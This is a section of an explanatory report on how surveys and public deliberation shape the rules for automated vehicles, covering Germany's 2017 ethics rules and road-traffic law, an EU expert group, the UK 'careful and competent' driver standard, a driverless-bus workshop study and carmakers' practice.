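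## Use of public judgments in ethics codes, law and public deliberation

Officials have ruled out some of the options that crash surveys put to the public. German officials did so on ethical and constitutional grounds, without a survey. British officials have asked the public more generally how well an automated vehicle should have to drive.

### The German ethics rules

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which published 20 rules in June 2017. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of Germany's automobile club and consumer federation. The commission reports holding five plenary meetings, a hearing with outside experts and some test drives, but mentions no survey or citizens' panel. Five of the rules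 are most relevant to the surveys.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| 2 | Licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers. |
| 5 | Vehicles should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. |
| 7 | When danger is unavoidable, vehicles must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. |
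| 8 | A choice between one human life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can standardize it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. |
| 9 | In an unavoidable accident, vehicles must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Offsetting victims against one another is forbidden, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. |

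Rule 7 matches one of the strongest preferences among Moral Machine respondents, for sparing humans over pets. The commission knew that the rule could go wrong, for example if damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill. It kept the rule simple because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 9 conflicts with the preference for sparing younger people found in the Moral Machine survey. Whether it conflicts with public opinion is less clear, because the share of people who want the car to ignore age ranges from a minority to a large majority, depending on how the question is worded. Most people agree with the rule on gender. The commission did not rely on majority opinion for either age or gender.

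Offsetting victims means accepting one person's death to save others. The commission bases its ban partly on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because that would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. A car may therefore not swerve into one person to save five. Most survey respondents would probably disagree, since surveys of nearly every format find a preference for saving the larger group.

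According to the commission, general programming is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. It adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

This condition is stricter than the argument for it, since the comparison with vaccination only requires that everyone's risk falls. Suppose drivers and pedestrians each face a yearly risk of death of 4 in 100,000. Software that lowers both risks to 3 meets the condition. Software that lowers the drivers' risk to 2 but raises the pedestrians' to 5 fails it, as it should if the aim is to protect everyone. But read literally, the condition also rules out software that lowers the drivers' risk to 2 and the pedestrians' to 3, although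 nobody would be worse off than with the first version.

The commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can be saved. It thought that choosing the action that leads to the fewest deaths was reasonable, but recommended further study. The experts therefore left some room for deciding by the number of lives saved, which is also what the public most consistently wants.

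They also objected that programming these decisions lets somebody other than the driver decide whether the driver dies. No survey could answer this objection, because it applies even if the decision follows the general consensus. In their example, a car on a mountain road comes upon several children. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or risk killing the children, but a programmer would have made that choice beforehand. The Technical University of Munich's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

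But leaving out an instruction does not give the choice back to the driver. The car will still act on software that somebody wrote. The children have no say either way, and a passenger in a driverless taxi may have no steering wheel. The objection is more persuasive against a state that prescribes self-sacrifice than against programming in general.

The rules also give little guidance on confusion costs. The Wuppertal researchers observe that no recommendation by the German, European or international commissions explicitly mentions the rule that turns probabilities into labels. They add that the phrase "as little risk as possible" in rule 5 makes the task sound like simply minimizing risk, but designers also have to keep the car usable. Rule 7 does not determine the ratio between the costs, because a needless stop can also injure people. Rule 9 would at least permit a cost table designed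 to reduce injuries overall.

Under rule 12, the public is entitled to information about the technology, and an independent expert body should review the guidance for programming it. The rule does not give the public a vote on that guidance.

### Germany's law on autonomous driving

Since July 2021, German law has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. The conditions are in section 1e of the road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. The vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives any further by personal characteristics. This clause has the same wording in the government's original bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur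 Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

A company therefore could not program a driverless car in Germany to favor the young, women, fit people or executives, however many survey respondents preferred it. The clause does not mention the number of victims, which is not a personal characteristic, so it leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting, though the constitutional court's judgment may still apply. It also covers only unavoidable danger to life, so it does not stop a car from keeping a greater distance from children in normal traffic.

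### The European expert group

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. Bonnefon, the report's lead author, had also worked on the Moral Machine, but the recommendations focus on how to share risk in traffic. Recommendation 5 says a car may behave differently around groups such as cyclists or wheelchair users to reduce existing inequalities in who gets hurt. The group thought that acceptable behavior in dilemmas could emerge from these risk-sharing principles.

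This could clash with the German rules. A car that always gives wheelchair users extra room complies with rule 9, because no accident is unavoidable yet. If it applied the same weights in the last second before a crash, it would be distinguishing between people by physical constitution, which the rule prohibits in unavoidable accidents. Engineers might have to switch off the extra weight before then, and it is hard to say when. The car would also have to recognize the groups, which the categories in the Wuppertal study did not allow.

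The group also recommended more user choice, with forms of consent that go beyond "take it or leave it". It did not think its principles could be applied mechanically from the top down, and it called for inclusive deliberation with the wider public to work out the details. This gives the public a bigger role than the German commission did. Surveys can contribute to this deliberation, but respondents do not hear each other's reasons.

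### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government must issue a statement of safety principles under which authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

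The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes several rounds of consultation on the standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. These percentages do not measure public opinion, because anyone could respond, including companies with a financial interest.

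The department published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026, with comments due by 9 September. The government expects the full legal framework to be in place by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents had called this too low, and a survey by the London company DG Cities had found that a higher standard could considerably increase public support. The department still preferred the lower standard because nobody had defined a higher one that regulators could measure, draft international rules use the same benchmark, and stricter requirements might delay vehicles that would save lives.

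These are reasonable grounds, but the chosen standard is not quantified either. The department cites research in which Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. We cannot tell from this whether the cars meet the standard, because the research compares them with average drivers, and nobody has measured how much safer a careful and competent driver is than an average one.

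The department also commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public discussed the standard. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues reported that participants moderately supported it but found its wording ambiguous. Participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. A survey that used the same wording without explaining it might therefore have underestimated support.

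Workshop participants described good driving as behavior, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom mentioned crash statistics. Most people who had answered the department's 2025 call for evidence did the same, and the department then based its draft principles on behavior. Driving examiners were already taking this approach, so the workshops were only one influence, but in this case the public's thinking did influence an official draft. The draft covers how a car should drive in general and does not rank victims.

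### A survey and two workshops about a driverless bus

In deliberation, unlike in a survey, people receive information and discuss the question before they give a judgment. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) used both methods to study the same imaginary service, a small driverless bus in a British town. They wanted to build an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what a community expects from such vehicles.

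The researchers recruited people for the online survey in November 2022, mostly through Facebook, and analyzed 1,502 responses. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

| The bus or its operator should | Average |
|---|---|
| share data with government investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
| not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
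| take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if it risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| take more risks to make up for lost time | 3.39 |

Fifteen people then attended one of two three-hour workshops in London. They discussed a bus edging into traffic to stay on schedule, a bus braking hard for an elderly pedestrian, and the use of data after a crash. They also ranked eight values. Safety of other road users came first on average, followed by trust and then obeying the rules of the road.

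Reed and colleagues were intrigued that workshop participants ranked obeying the rules so high when it had scored near the bottom in the survey. Much of this difference probably comes from differences in the questions. The survey score for legality fell whenever a respondent wanted the bus to cross a white line to save a pedestrian. In the workshops, the scenario about rules concerned a bus that was running late, and survey respondents also opposed breaking rules to save time. However, survey respondents tended to let the bus break a rule to make way for an ambulance, while most workshop participants who discussed this did not.

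Under German law, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop in a safe state and propose a maneuver to a human supervisor, who can approve it. This procedure would help at a traffic light stuck on red, an example one workshop participant raised, but it would be too slow when a pedestrian steps into the road.

Reed and colleagues derived several "ethical red lines" from the discussions, including that a vehicle should protect all road users equally. Not all participants agreed with this. Some thought that a moped rider who followed the bus too closely was "fair game", and one distinguished between killing children and killing adults. The researchers concluded that opinions on many topics were too diverse for people to agree on a mathematical description. The Wuppertal survey averaged its answers, which produces a result even when people disagree.

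### Whether discussion changed people's views

At the start and end of each workshop, participants rated from 1 to 10 how convinced they were that self-driving services would benefit them and their community. The average stayed at 5.88 in the first workshop, although five of the eight participants changed their rating, two upward and three downward. In the second workshop, the average rose from 6.71 to 7.29. Across both workshops, five people became more positive and three became less positive. One of the five went from 6 to 8 but wrote only about concerns, such as lost jobs, so that rating may be a mistake.

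These ratings measure enthusiasm for the technology. Nobody recorded what participants thought about rules or risk beforehand, so we do not know whether the discussion changed those judgments. The researchers could have found out by giving participants some of the survey statements at both the start and the end.

Selection was also a problem. Participants came through Facebook or the survey, and nine others who had accepted an invitation did not turn up. The workshops took place at a test center for self-driving vehicles, and one participant said they would not have come if they had thought the vehicles were a bad idea. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample, a percentage would have had a margin of error of about 25 points. Workshops this small can help researchers learn what reasons people give, but not estimate how many people share them.

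A British trial of automated vehicles shows how large the selection effect can be. DG Cities reports that 68.3% of participants thought before their ride that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones, and 83.6% thought so afterward. In its national survey, only 29.9% expected them to be safer than traditional vehicles. The 15-point rise after the ride was therefore much smaller than the 38-point gap between participants and the national sample beforehand. The questions may have differed somewhat, but it would be a mistake to treat the 83.6% as a forecast of what the public will think after trying the vehicles.

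Larger dialogues can include more kinds of places. The UK government's *Great self driving exploration* worked with people in rural Alnwick, the town of Taunton and the city of Manchester, and reported separate findings for each. This partly answers the objection that Londoners, who have plenty of buses, should not speak for everyone, but the people who agree to take part may still differ from their neighbors.

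The organizers' aims also matter. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, criticize a common model of public engagement in which greater awareness is supposed to lead to acceptance and then adoption. They argue that this model treats people as users rather than citizens. A workshop that measures success by rising enthusiasm fits this model. Citizens might instead want their council to spend the money on improving other transport, as one participant in Reed and colleagues' first workshop did.

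A better test would combine the two methods. Researchers could draw several hundred people at random, invite half of them to a discussion and survey everyone before and after it. The uninvited half would show how much opinions change without discussion. To keep the comparison fair, researchers would have to count people who were invited but did not attend as part of the invited half.

### What the industry says and does

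Carmakers have a reason to care about public judgment even without a law that requires it. The Wuppertal paper, which has co-authors from Volkswagen and CARIAD, includes an industry perspective and cites a vehicle-safety definition under which a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. An engineer who has to show that a car is free of unreasonable risk therefore needs some idea of what society accepts, and a survey is one way to get it.

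The authors think the survey method might be used in design, under certain conditions. Engineers would have to assess the vision software together with parts such as the path planner, because safety is a property of the whole vehicle. Respondents must also clearly understand what they are rating. The authors suggest comparing the software with what people see in the same scene, instead of asking what they expect a machine to see. This would avoid the unfamiliar cost scale, but it would not establish how many false alarms engineers should accept.

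The industry section also describes the rate of false detections as almost unchanged under the public's costs. That may be right if the rate is measured as a share of everything in the image that is not a person. But the paper's figures for recall and precision imply that the passengers' costs produced about a third more false detections of humans than the equal-cost rule. A manufacturer would need to know how many of these would make the car brake.

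Humanising Autonomy, which makes software for predicting pedestrians' behavior, commented on the bus study. It wants ethical requirements to apply to each component as well as to the finished vehicle, and it warns against too much regulation. Requirements for components would help a carmaker choose between suppliers, but Humanising Autonomy has an interest in recommending them because it advertises its software as more trustworthy than its competitors'.

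No carmaker or driverless-taxi company appears to have said publicly that it uses survey answers to decide how its vehicles classify objects, distribute risk or choose between victims. Companies publish little about these settings, so some may use survey answers privately. The Wuppertal paper is the closest known case, but it tested the public's answers only on photographs.
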